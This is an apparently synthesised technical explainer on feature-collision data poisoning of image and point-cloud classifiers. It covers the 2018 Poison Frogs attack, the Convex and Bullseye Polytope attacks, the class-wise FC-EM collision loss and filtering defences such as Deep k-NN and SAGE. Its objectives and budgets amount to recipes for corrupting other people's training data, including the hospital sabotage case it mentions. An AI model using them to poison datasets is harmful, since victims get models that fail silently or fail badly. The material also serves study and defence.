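# Feature-collision data poisoning: degrading a classifier by clustering its training features

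## Background: poisoned training data, features and perturbation budgets

Feature-collision data poisoning alters a neural network's training examples so that the trained network makes mistakes its builder did not expect. Each alteration is small, usually too small for a person to notice, and every label stays correct. The poisoner chooses the alterations by their effect on the examples' features, the lists of numbers that represent the examples inside the network. In the original 2018 attack, the poisoner moved the features of the altered examples close to those of one test image that the poisoner wanted misclassified, which is why the method is called a "collision". In the class-wise form, which dates from 2024, the poisoner clusters the features of examples from the same class and moves the classes apart. A network trained on the clustered data fits it easily but then performs badly on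 ordinary data.

Poisoning means any attack on the training stage of a machine-learning system. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers attacked a program that generated signatures of computer worms. It classifies poisoning attacks by the damage they do. An availability attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. A targeted attack changes the model's prediction on a few inputs chosen by the attacker. A backdoor attack trains the model to misclassify any input that contains a certain trigger, such as a small patch added to an image, without changing its other predictions. The 2018 feature collision was a targeted attack, and the class-wise form is an availability attack.

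### Features and cosine similarity

An image classifier takes in an array of pixel values and puts out one score for each class. For the purposes of poisoning it helps to cut the network in two just before its last layer, as Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, do when they write the classifier as

$$f = h \circ g, \qquad z = g(x).$$

The feature extractor $g$ is everything up to the cut, and its output $z$ is the example's feature vector, or embedding. In ResNet-18, a small image network used in much of this literature, $z$ has 512 coordinates. The remaining part, $h$, is linear. For each class $k$, it computes the score $w_k \cdot z + b_k$, where $w_k$ is a weight vector and $b_k$ is a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts $g$ and $h$ together to lower a loss, normally cross-entropy, which is computed by converting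 the scores into probabilities and taking minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability.

The last layer computes its scores from $z$ alone. Two photographs that no person would confuse therefore get the same scores if their feature vectors are equal, and two that look identical can get very different scores if their feature vectors are far apart. In a purely linear classifier, as the 2026 paper points out, $g$ leaves its input unchanged, so a small change to the image is an equally small change to the features. In a deep network, small changes to the pixels can grow as they pass through the layers, which gives the poisoner much more room to alter the features.

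To say that two feature vectors are "close" one needs a measure, and the class-wise methods mostly use cosine similarity:

$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}.$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the similarity of $(3,4)$ to $(6,8)$ is 1, although the second vector is twice as long; to $(4,3)$ it is $24/25 = 0.96$, and to $(4,-3)$ it is 0. Cosine similarity is used here because it does not depend on length. Modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them, and Zhu and colleagues argue that this rescaling often defeats attempts to pull features together by reducing the Euclidean distance between them. Multiplying every feature vector by ten multiplies every distance by ten but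 leaves every cosine similarity unchanged.

### What the poisoner may change

Suppose the clean training set consists of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The poisoner adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each example and releases the pairs $(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$. This is called the clean-label setting because the labels are unchanged and still look right to a person who checks them. It describes cases where the poisoner supplies the data and somebody else labels it. NIST gives the example of malware analysis, where anyone can submit a file to a shared platform and antivirus software assigns the label.

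In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), the poisoner can perturb the entire training set but does not control the training or know the victim's architecture, initial weights or training routine. The poisoner therefore trains their own network, the surrogate model, computes the perturbations on it, and relies on the effect carrying over to the victim model, which someone else trains later. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) specifies that whoever collects the perturbed data has neither the clean originals nor the perturbations. The measure of success is the victim model's accuracy on clean test data.

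Two of these assumptions favor the poisoner. The first is that the poisoner can alter the whole training set. Early availability attacks on simpler models often changed only a small portion of the data, whereas the attacks that work on deep networks generally perturb all of it. The second is that the victim starts from random weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Priors Backfire* that practitioners commonly start from a network pretrained on other data, and that most work on these perturbations has ignored this case.

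Written out in full, the poisoner's problem has two levels:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{clean test data}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x),\, y\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big) \quad\text{and each } \delta_i \text{ stays within the budget.}$$

The second line describes the victim, who picks the weights $\theta$ that best fit the perturbed data. The first line describes the poisoner, who wants those weights to give a high loss $\mathcal{L}$ on clean data. Nobody can solve this problem directly for a neural network. Fowl and colleagues explain that a single improvement to $\delta$ would require running the victim's whole training and then differentiating back through every step. Practical methods therefore replace the problem with an easier one.

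### Protection and sabotage

Those two lines don't depend on who owns the data or whether the victim had permission to train on it, so the same technique can serve opposite purposes. A photographer can perturb pictures before posting them so that a company that scrapes them gets a useless model. A saboteur can do the same to a dataset that a hospital is about to train on. In both cases, the perturbations come from the same optimisation and have the same effect on the network.

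Researchers use different terms depending on whether they treat the perturbation as protection or as an attack. Those interested in protection use the term "unlearnable examples" for training data that its owner has perturbed so that models trained on it generalise poorly to data outside the training set. They often call the owner the "defender" and the scraper the "attacker", as do Liu and colleagues, who also list "availability attacks", "generalization attacks" and "delusive attacks" as synonyms for unlearnable examples. Security researchers call the owner the "poisoner" and the scraper the "victim". *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a survey based on this reversal of roles, and *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between unlearnable examples and availability poisoning to intent.

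The intent behind a perturbation is not always clear, though. Fowl and colleagues imagine a social media company that perturbs its users' photographs before displaying them. This protects the users from facial-recognition firms, and it also preserves the company's advantage over competitors who lack the clean originals. *Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024), which uses class-wise perturbations, states that its aim is to stop unauthorised training, but warns that malicious parties could use the same perturbations to corrupt 3D models.

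The two users face different difficulties. An owner already has the data but gets only one attempt because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the owner cannot recompute the perturbation after release, while the scraper can keep trying countermeasures. A saboteur must first gain control of somebody else's training data, which NIST considers hard to do in the real world. Availability attacks usually show up in routine accuracy checks because the drop in accuracy is so large. Being noticed is a failure for a saboteur, but an owner may be content if the scraper notices the problem and throws the pictures away.

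### A hard limit: the ℓ∞ budget

Without a limit on $\delta$ the problem would be trivial, since the poisoner could replace every picture with noise. For images the usual limit applies to each pixel value separately. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is its largest coordinate in absolute terms, and the constraint is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 8/255.$$

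Image files store colour intensities as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, for example from 120 to anywhere between 112 and 128. Researchers commonly treat changes this small as imperceptible. The poisoner can still change every value independently, and a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. The damage depends on the direction of these changes, since Fowl and colleagues found that random noise within the same budget lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by only about four percentage points.

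The standard tool for finding a good perturbation inside this limit is projected gradient descent (PGD). To lower a loss, it repeats the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta - \alpha\cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel value. Each step moves the value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the opposite direction, and clipping then brings any perturbation that exceeds the limit back to it. With a limit of 8/255, a perturbation of 7.9/255 that grows by 0.2/255 reaches 8.1/255 and is clipped to 8/255. Changing the minus sign to a plus raises the loss instead. MI-UE, a 2026 image method by Zhu and colleagues, takes ten steps of 0.2/255 in each of 100 rounds, so a pixel value that starts unperturbed needs at least four rounds to use up its budget.

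### A penalty: the Chamfer distance

Point clouds need something else. A point cloud is a set of points in space that together trace the surface of an object, such as a chair, a blood vessel or a face, and the points come in no particular order. Limits on individual coordinates suit them badly. A point that slides along the surface ends up near other points and nobody sees a difference, while a point that moves the same distance away from the surface stands out as a stray dot. Zhu and colleagues show that perturbations under such limits do leave visible strays, and they measure the change with the Chamfer distance instead. For clouds $x$ and $x'$ with $n$ and $n'$ points it is

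$$D_c(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p\in x}\min_{q\in x'}\|p-q\|_2^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{q\in x'}\min_{p\in x}\|q-p\|_2^2.$$

Each point finds its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, and the formula averages the squared distances, once in each direction.

Suppose a cloud has two points, (0,0,0) and (1,0,0). If the second point moves sideways to (1, 0.1, 0), its squared distance from its old position is 0.01. Each direction contributes half of that, so the Chamfer distance is 0.01. If the second point instead moves inwards to (0.2, 0, 0), the two directions contribute different amounts. From the original cloud to the new one, the nearest neighbour of (1,0,0) is 0.8 away, which contributes 0.64/2 = 0.32. From the new cloud to the original, the moved point is nearest to the origin, 0.2 away, which contributes 0.04/2 = 0.02. The total is 0.34. Listing the two points in the opposite order does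 not change the Chamfer distance, although a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison would give a difference of 1.

The second move also shows why clipping no longer works. Halfway along, the moved point acquired a different nearest neighbour, and with a thousand points such switches happen all over the cloud. The perturbations within a given Chamfer distance therefore have no simple boundary to which a step could return. The usual solution is to add the distance to the loss as a penalty and minimise

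$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y) + \beta\, D_c(x+\delta,\,x),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much distortion the poisoner will accept for a given gain. The difference from a hard limit is considerable. Under a hard limit, movement within the budget is free and the optimiser has no reason to leave any of it unused. Under a penalty distortion always has a price, no ceiling is guaranteed, and one learns how large the perturbation is by measuring it afterwards.

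### The two baselines, EM and AP

Most new methods in this area compare themselves with two from 2021, and the two look like opposites. The first is error-minimising noise, or EM, which Huang and colleagues introduced in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021). It solves

$$\min_{\theta}\,\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

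The poisoner trains the surrogate's weights $\theta$ on the perturbed data for a while, then fixes the weights and uses PGD to adjust the perturbations so that the same loss falls further, then repeats both steps. Papers often describe this as bilevel optimisation, but Li and colleagues are right to call it an alternating min-min problem, since both steps minimise the same loss, which doesn't involve clean test data. The poisoner hopes the loss becomes small because the noise alone is enough to predict the label. A victim model then learns the noise and neglects the image. A pattern like this, which easily predicts the training labels but is absent from clean test data, is called a shortcut.

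The second baseline, adversarial poisons or AP, comes from Fowl and colleagues and pushes the loss up:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The weights $\theta^*$ belong to a surrogate model that the poisoner trained on clean data and then froze. The results are adversarial examples, inputs with a faint perturbation that makes a trained network misclassify them. Researchers had mostly studied these as attacks on finished models, but here they serve as training data with their original labels. The examples must be strong to work as poison. Liu and colleagues recall that perturbations from 20 steps of PGD failed, while those from 250 steps worked. A class-targeted variant pushes each class towards one particular wrong class. For example, pictures of hens acquire features that the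 surrogate associates with ostriches but keep the label "hen".

EM lowers the loss and AP raises it, but both can ruin the victim because they evaluate the loss on different networks. EM uses a surrogate that has been training on the noise, while AP uses one trained only on clean images. In an experiment on AP, Fowl and colleagues gave the perturbed images the wrong labels that the surrogate had assigned to them. A new network trained on these relabelled images did almost as well on clean data as one trained on clean images. The perturbations evidently carry usable information about the wrong class, so training on them under the original labels resembles training on mislabelled data.

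AP is also simpler to run because it needs one frozen network and can process images as they arrive, whereas EM needs the entire training set at once. Both methods compute their loss from the class scores, which the linear layer outputs, so they control the feature vectors only indirectly. Feature-collision methods compute the loss directly from the feature vector $g(x+\delta)$.

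## Colliding with a single target: where the name comes from

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the single-target attack that gave feature collision its name. The attacker cannot alter the target image, so they have to influence the classifier through its training data. The paper's example is a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but can add to the filter's training data by emailing people inside the organisation that trains it.

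### Making one poison

The attacker picks a target image $t$ from the test set, say an airplane, and decides that the network should take it for a frog. They then pick an ordinary picture of a frog, the base image $b$, and look for a poison $p$ that looks like the base but has the features of the target:

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|g(x)-g(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the feature vectors of the poison and the target. The second is the squared distance between the pixels of the poison and the base, weighted by $\beta$ as the Chamfer penalty is. This second term keeps the poison looking like a frog, so the label stays correct.

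The search starts from the base and repeats two steps. A gradient step of size $\lambda$ brings the features closer to the target's and gives an intermediate image $\hat{x}$. The second step pulls the pixels back towards the base:

$$x \leftarrow \frac{\hat{x}+\lambda\beta\, b}{1+\lambda\beta}.$$

If $\lambda\beta = 0.25$ and the gradient step has moved a pixel value from 100 to 110, the second step moves it back to $(110+25)/1.25 = 108$. The attacker needs the weights of the victim's feature extractor to compute the gradient step, but doesn't need to know the rest of the training data. Shafahi and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker has these weights by arguing that many practitioners reuse the same few public networks.

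### Why the decision boundary moves

A network trained on clean data would call the poison an airplane, since its features are those of an airplane. Now suppose the victim keeps the feature extractor fixed and retrains the last layer on data that include the poison, labelled "frog". Let $m(z) = w\cdot z + c$ be the frog score minus the airplane score, so that a positive value means "frog". Training pushes $m(g(p))$ above zero. For the target, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

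$$m(g(t)) \;\ge\; m(g(p)) - \|w\|_2\,\|g(p)-g(t)\|_2.$$

If the poison's score difference is 2, the length of $w$ is 0.5 and the two feature vectors are 3 apart, then the target's score difference is at least $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, and the classifier labels the airplane a frog. Training does not correct this error, because the target is a test image that the victim never trains on.

### The 2018 experiments

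Shafahi and colleagues first tried the attack on transfer learning, where the victim takes a network trained on other data and trains only a new last layer. They used InceptionV3 to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poison image, and it succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Test accuracy, 99.5% without poison, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.4. The poison rotated the boundary between dogs and fish by 23 degrees on average. The attack still succeeded every time when no pixel value could change by more than 2 out of 255.

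The setting favoured the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit one odd "dog" among the fish without fitting the other images any less well. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a perfect success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning.

The attack was much weaker when the victim retrained every layer. A single poison image failed against a small AlexNet (an early image network) pretrained on CIFAR-10. The last layer's boundary hardly moved. Retraining instead corrected the weakness in the early layers that the poison relied on, so the poison's features moved back among the frogs while the target stayed among the airplanes.

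To keep poison and target together, Shafahi and colleagues blended a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each base image before optimising it, and used 50 poisons made from different bases. This raised the success rate to about 60% when the target was a bird and the bases were dogs. With airplane targets and frog bases, the rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified least confidently. The attack failed when they removed any one of the blending, the variety of bases or the optimisation.

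### From a point to a polytope

A collision computed on one feature extractor often disappears on another. Two networks trained on the same images arrange their features differently, so a poison that coincides with the target in one may be far from it in the other. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the need for full knowledge of the victim's model as the attack's main practical limit.

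An attacker could make a poison image that collides with the target in many surrogate networks at once, and hope that the victim's network behaves similarly. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* and found it too demanding, because every coordinate of the feature vector has to match in every network. This can mean thousands of constraints on one image, and the optimiser tends to meet them by adding visible parts of the target to the poison. When they attacked a picture of a fish using pictures of hooks, a fish tail was visible in one of the poisoned hook pictures.

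Their own attack, Convex Polytope, asks for less. It uses several poisons $p_1,\dots,p_k$ and tries to surround the target with them, so that its feature vector is a weighted average of theirs. Suppose a linear classifier puts every poison on the frog side, so that $m(g(p_j)) > 0$ for each $j$. If the weights $c_j$ are non-negative and add up to 1, then

$$m\Big(\sum_j c_j\, g(p_j)\Big) = \sum_j c_j\, m(g(p_j)) > 0,$$

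so the target is on the frog side too, however far it is from any single poison. The converse also holds: if the target lies outside the region the poisons enclose, called their convex hull, some linear classifier separates it from all of them. With $m$ surrogate extractors $g_1,\dots,g_m$, the attack solves

$$\min_{\{c_{ij}\},\{p_j\}} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|g_i(t)-\sum_j c_{ij}\,g_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|g_i(t)\|^2}$$

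with $c_{ij}\ge 0$, $\sum_j c_{ij}=1$ and each poison within $\epsilon$ of its base. The weights may differ between networks, so the target can sit anywhere inside the hull in each of them.

In the main test, the target was a CIFAR-10 frog image and the poisons were five ship images in a training set of 500. The attacker used 18 surrogates and could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, about three times 8/255. Against eight victim networks whose weights the attacker had not seen, plain collision never succeeded more than half the time, while Convex Polytope succeeded nearly half the time or more against most of them. Convex Polytope almost never worked against victims that retrained all their layers until Zhu, Huang and colleagues applied the same objective to several layers at once, which raised success above 60% on architectures included among the surrogates.

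### Moving the target to the centre

Convex Polytope's loss reaches zero as soon as the target is inside the hull, so the optimiser stops with the target near the edge. Imagine features with only one coordinate, poisons at 0 and 10 and a target at 1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 reproduce the target exactly and the loss is zero, but a victim network that places the target two units lower puts it outside. Bullseye Polytope, which Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of that name, fixes every weight at $1/k$:

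$$\min_{\{p_j\}} \; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|g_i(t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_j g_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|g_i(t)\|^2}.$$

In the example, the poisons' average is 5, so the loss is positive and the optimiser keeps moving the poisons until the target is in the middle. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights, to check that centring the target mattered and not just fixing the weights in advance. The attack generally did better when the weights were more even.

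Dropping the search for weights also saves a lot of time. For five poisons in transfer learning, Convex Polytope took 1,002 minutes and Bullseye Polytope took 47. A slower variant of Bullseye Polytope, which averages the features over three random versions of each surrogate, took 88 minutes and succeeded 7.44 percentage points more often than Convex Polytope. When victims retrained every layer, its lead grew to 26.75 points. Both attacks still depended on the attacker having similar data. When the surrogates and the victim's extractor shared no training images, success fell to between 20% and 25%.

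The attacks' inventors chose the set-ups behind these figures. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that small changes in the set-up could greatly alter the results, and built a common benchmark. It gives the attacker a single network and a perturbation budget of 8/255, picks targets and bases at random, and runs 100 trials. The table shows the success rates, in percent, that Aghakhani and colleagues report, including those for two victim architectures they added. "From scratch" means the victim starts from random weights.

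| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, known extractor | CIFAR-10 transfer, unknown architecture | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 4–7 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 4–8 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 6–9 | 2.33 | 44 |

Feature collision's success rate drops from 100% on dogs and fish to 22% here, even though the attacker still knows the extractor. Against an unfamiliar architecture, the three attacks are almost equally weak. Bullseye Polytope's 44% on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, is surprising because the attack was not designed for victims that train from scratch.

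### Finding the poisons by their neighbours

An image labelled "frog" stands out if its features lie among those of airplanes. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this to filter training data in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For each training image, the defender finds the $k$ images with the nearest feature vectors and discards the image if its label is not the most common among them. With five poisons and $k = 11$, a poison has at most four other poisons among its neighbours, so airplanes outnumber them. In general $k$ should exceed twice the number of poisons. The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ between one and two times the size of a class.

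The filter caught 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and discarded 0.6% of the clean images. It caught all 510 Convex Polytope poisons while discarding 4.3% of the clean images, and no attack succeeded afterwards.

Aghakhani and colleagues found that with ten poisons and $k = 8$, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded against the filter 31.25% of the time, compared with 3.25% for Convex Polytope. Its success rate fell to 0.25% at $k = 22$, just over twice the number of poisons. The filter is less effective when the target belongs to none of the training classes, because the poisons then have no surrounding cluster of correctly labelled images to outvote them. When the target was a flower and the classes were those of CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time at $k = 50$, and stopping it required a $k$ above 150.

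A newer test suggests that a defender can stop the attack without finding most of the poisons. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, put 500 poisons into CIFAR-10 and varied the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 22/255. Deep k-NN found 34 to 219 of the feature-collision and Bullseye Polytope poisons, far fewer than in 2019. Yet success fell to 0–20%, from 15–35% for feature collision and 95–100% for Bullseye Polytope without a defence. This is probably because the poisons whose features came closest to the target do the most harm and are also the easiest for the filter to catch.

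SAGE requires the defender to supply 22 images that an expert has checked, two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons. It then scores every other image by its cosine similarity to these, using an extractor trained on a separate dataset. It found at least 489 of the 500 poisons on average and cut the success rate of both attacks to zero, while removing fewer than 1,000 of the 50,000 training images. Between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. The two confirmed poisons are hard to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this general kind.

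Another 2026 method starts from an error the victim has already noticed. *PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) splits the images of the wrongly predicted class into two clusters and uses their distances from the misclassified target to decide which holds the poisons. It reports 99% precision and 95% recall against Bullseye Polytope. These results deserve caution because the paper's equation selects the nearer cluster, while its printed algorithm selects the farther one. Also, poisoning 10–20% of the data in the test reduced accuracy to 36.7%, which any victim would notice.

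### More than one photograph of the target

An attacker who wants a car misclassified on the road cannot know exactly which photograph the network will receive. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore replaced $g(t)$ with the average features of several photographs of the same car. In transfer learning, using five photographs instead of one, while keeping the number of poisons at five, raised the success rate on unseen angles by over 16 points to 49.56%.

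Gradient matching has overtaken feature matching for targeted attacks on networks trained from scratch. Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, tested the averaged collision on such networks, with 1% of the data poisoned and a perturbation budget of 16/255. It succeeded on 15–48% of unseen views of a car, depending on the architecture, and on 15–38% of unseen birds of a chosen species. When the attacker did not know the victim's architecture, success on the cars fell to 3–10%. Their own gradient-matching attack succeeded on 76–90% of the car views and 51–71% of the birds. It makes the poisons change the network's weights in the same direction, and by the same amount, as training on mislabelled targets would.

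### Success on the target

All these papers judge an attack by its success rate, the share of trials in which the target receives the label the attacker chose. If the attacker wanted a bird labeled as a dog and the network labels it a truck, Shafahi and colleagues count the attack as a failure. A successful attack barely changes overall accuracy, which is what the attackers want. In a test set of 10,000 images, one misclassified target lowers it by 0.01 percentage points. When Aghakhani and colleagues went from three poisons to ten, success rose from 28% to 57.75% while clean test accuracy fell from 91.92% to 91.60%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the averaged collision lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on the cars by about 0.3 points. The class-wise form of feature collision has no target image, and its users want clean test accuracy to fall as far as possible.

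## The class-wise collision loss

The class-wise attack uses the training examples themselves as targets. The poisoner moves the features of each example towards those of its own class and away from those of all other classes. Zhu and colleagues introduced this attack for point clouds in 2024 and called it Feature Collision Error-Minimization (FC-EM).

The attack processes the training data in mini-batches, small random groups of examples. Let $B$ be the batch and $z_j = g(x_j+\delta_j)$ the feature vector of the perturbed example $j$. The collision loss for that example is

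$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fc}}(j) = -\log \frac{\sum_{k\in B,\; y_k = y_j} \exp\big(s(z_j,z_k)/t\big)}{\sum_{k\in B} \exp\big(s(z_j,z_k)/t\big)},$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $t$ is a positive number called the temperature. The exponential turns each similarity into a positive weight. The numerator adds up the weights of the examples that share $j$'s label, and the denominator adds up all the weights, so the fraction is the share of the total that belongs to $j$'s own class. Minus the logarithm of this share is near zero when the share is close to 1 and grows as the share shrinks. The poisoner averages the loss over the batch and adjusts the perturbations to reduce it, which raises similarity within classes and lowers it between them. Raising the loss instead would make the classes overlap.

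Each perturbation also affects the losses of the other examples, because $z_j$ appears in their sums too. The labels matter only in whether two of them match, so swapping the names "chair" and "table" throughout the dataset would leave every loss unchanged.

The loss also does not depend on why two feature vectors are similar. Two chair images may have similar features because the network recognises chairs, or because their perturbations affect it in the same way. The poisoner can change only the perturbations, so any improvement in the loss has to come from them.

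### Its origin in contrastive learning

Zhu and colleagues name SimCLR as their inspiration. Chen, Kornblith, Norouzi and Hinton introduced SimCLR in 2020 as a way to train an image network without labels. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to give both copies similar features. For a copy $i$ whose partner is $j(i)$, the loss is

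$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(s(z_i,z_{j(i)})/t\big)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp\big(s(z_i,z_a)/t\big)}.$$

The partner is called the positive, and all other copies are called negatives. A batch of 64 images yields 128 copies, so each copy has one positive and 126 negatives.

SimCLR doesn't use labels, so it treats two different photographs of frogs as negatives and pushes their features apart. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla et al., 2020) prevents this by using labels to treat every other example of the same class as a positive. The collision loss uses the same positives, but it adds them up and takes one logarithm of the total, whereas the supervised loss, as written in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025), takes a separate logarithm for each positive and then averages the results.

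The collision loss can be much smaller than the supervised contrastive loss. Suppose an example has two classmates in its batch, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, and one example from another class, with a similarity of 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the collision loss is about 0.02 because the nearer classmate supplies nearly all the weight. The supervised contrastive loss is about 4.0, most of it due to the distant classmate. One close classmate is enough to make the collision loss small, so a class could in principle form several separate clusters. Random batches counteract this because each example is repeatedly compared with different classmates.

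Zhu and colleagues do not compare the two versions as poisons. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) preferred separate logarithms because they gave better results. This is weak evidence here because those results came from training a language model, and the single-logarithm version also reversed the sign of the similarities in the numerator.

Contrastive learning adjusts the network's weights to learn useful features. FC-EM uses the collision loss only to adjust the data, and it alternates these adjustments with ordinary surrogate training, as EM does.

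### A worked example

Consider an example with one classmate and two examples of other classes in its batch. Its similarity to the classmate is 0.6, and its similarities to the other two are 0.5 and 0.4. At $t = 0.1$ the three weights are $e^6 \approx 403$, $e^5 \approx 148$ and $e^4 \approx 55$. Leaving out the example's similarity to itself, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{403}{403+148+55} \approx 0.41.$$

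If the poisoner changes the similarities to 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the weights become about 8,103, 2.7 and 1, and the loss drops to about 0.0005. The table lists the losses for both cases at two temperatures, and then with the example itself included in the sums.

| Similarity to classmate; to others | $t = 0.1$ | $t = 1$ | $t = 0.1$, example itself included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6; 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.009 |
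| 0.9; 0.1 and 0 | 0.0005 | 0.62 | 0.0001 |

At $t = 1$, the same improvement in the features lowers the loss only from 1.00 to 0.62. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, so at this temperature the loss in the first case is almost as high as it would be with no clusters. Even a perfect arrangement, with a similarity of 1 to the classmate and −1 to both others, would leave a loss of 0.24.

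### What the temperature does

The temperature also determines which examples the optimiser moves most. Let $S$ be the total weight of the same-class examples and $D$ that of the others, so that the loss is $-\log\frac{S}{S+D}$. Its derivatives with respect to a single similarity $s_k$ are

$$\frac{1}{t}\cdot\frac{e^{s_k/t}}{S+D}\;\text{ (other class)}, \qquad -\frac{1}{t}\cdot\frac{e^{s_k/t}}{S}\cdot\frac{D}{S+D}\;\text{ (same class)}.$$

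The optimiser lowers a similarity if its derivative is positive and raises it if the derivative is negative. In the first case of the example, at $t = 0.1$, the derivative is 2.45 for the other-class example with similarity 0.5 and 0.90 for the one with similarity 0.4, so the optimiser pushes the nearer one away 2.7 times as hard. At $t = 1$ the derivatives are 0.33 and 0.30, and it pushes both away almost equally hard. A low temperature thus concentrates the optimisation on "hard negatives", the examples of other classes whose features are already close.

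A low temperature also makes all the forces stronger. The pull towards the classmate is 3.35 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.63 at $t = 1$. *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that for one example with a single positive, the vector of these derivatives has length at most $\sqrt{2}/t$, which is 14.1 at $t = 0.1$ and 1.41 at $t = 1$. Strength matters for point clouds, where the collision loss competes with the Chamfer penalty, but it matters less under a pixel budget because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient.

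FC-EM and MI-UE both use a temperature of 0.1, and neither paper reports results at any other temperature. *ZeroR@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026), a paper on classifying Nepali memes, takes a similar value, 0.07, from Khosla and colleagues and warns that low temperatures can make training unstable. That warning is about training a network's weights, and the best temperature for computing perturbations may be different.

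### Does an example count itself?

Both contrastive losses leave the example itself out of the sums, but the formula that Zhu and colleagues print for FC-EM includes it, because its sums run over the whole batch. An example's similarity to itself is always 1, which at $t = 0.1$ adds $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$ to both numerator and denominator. In the worked example, this reduces the loss from 0.41 to 0.009, although the features are no better clustered.

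The self-term has no gradient of its own, because no perturbation can change an example's similarity to itself, but its large weight also weakens the other gradients unequally. The pushes away from the two other-class examples become about 37 times weaker, while the pull towards the same-class example becomes about 2,000 times weaker. Optimisation would then act almost entirely to separate the classes and would do little to tighten them.

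How much this matters depends on the number of classmates in a batch. MI-UE uses batches of 512 on CIFAR-10, so an example has about 50 classmates. At a similarity of 0.6 their combined weight is about 20,000, close to that of the self-term, and at 0.9 it is about 400,000, which makes the self-term negligible. FC-EM uses batches of 128, and its main dataset, ModelNet40, contains computer-designed objects in 40 classes, so an example has only about three classmates. Their combined weight at a similarity of 0.9 is about the same as that of the self-term. Anyone reproducing FC-EM should therefore check whether the published code masks the self-term.

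### Batch size

The loss can pull an example towards its class only if the batch contains another member of that class. Networks for point clouds usually train on batches of 32. If the 40 classes of ModelNet40 were equally common, an example would be the only member of its class 46% of the time in a batch of 32, and about 4% of the time in a batch of 128. For such an example, leaving out the self-term makes the numerator zero and the loss infinite. Keeping the self-term makes the loss finite, but the loss then only pushes the example away from the others in the batch.

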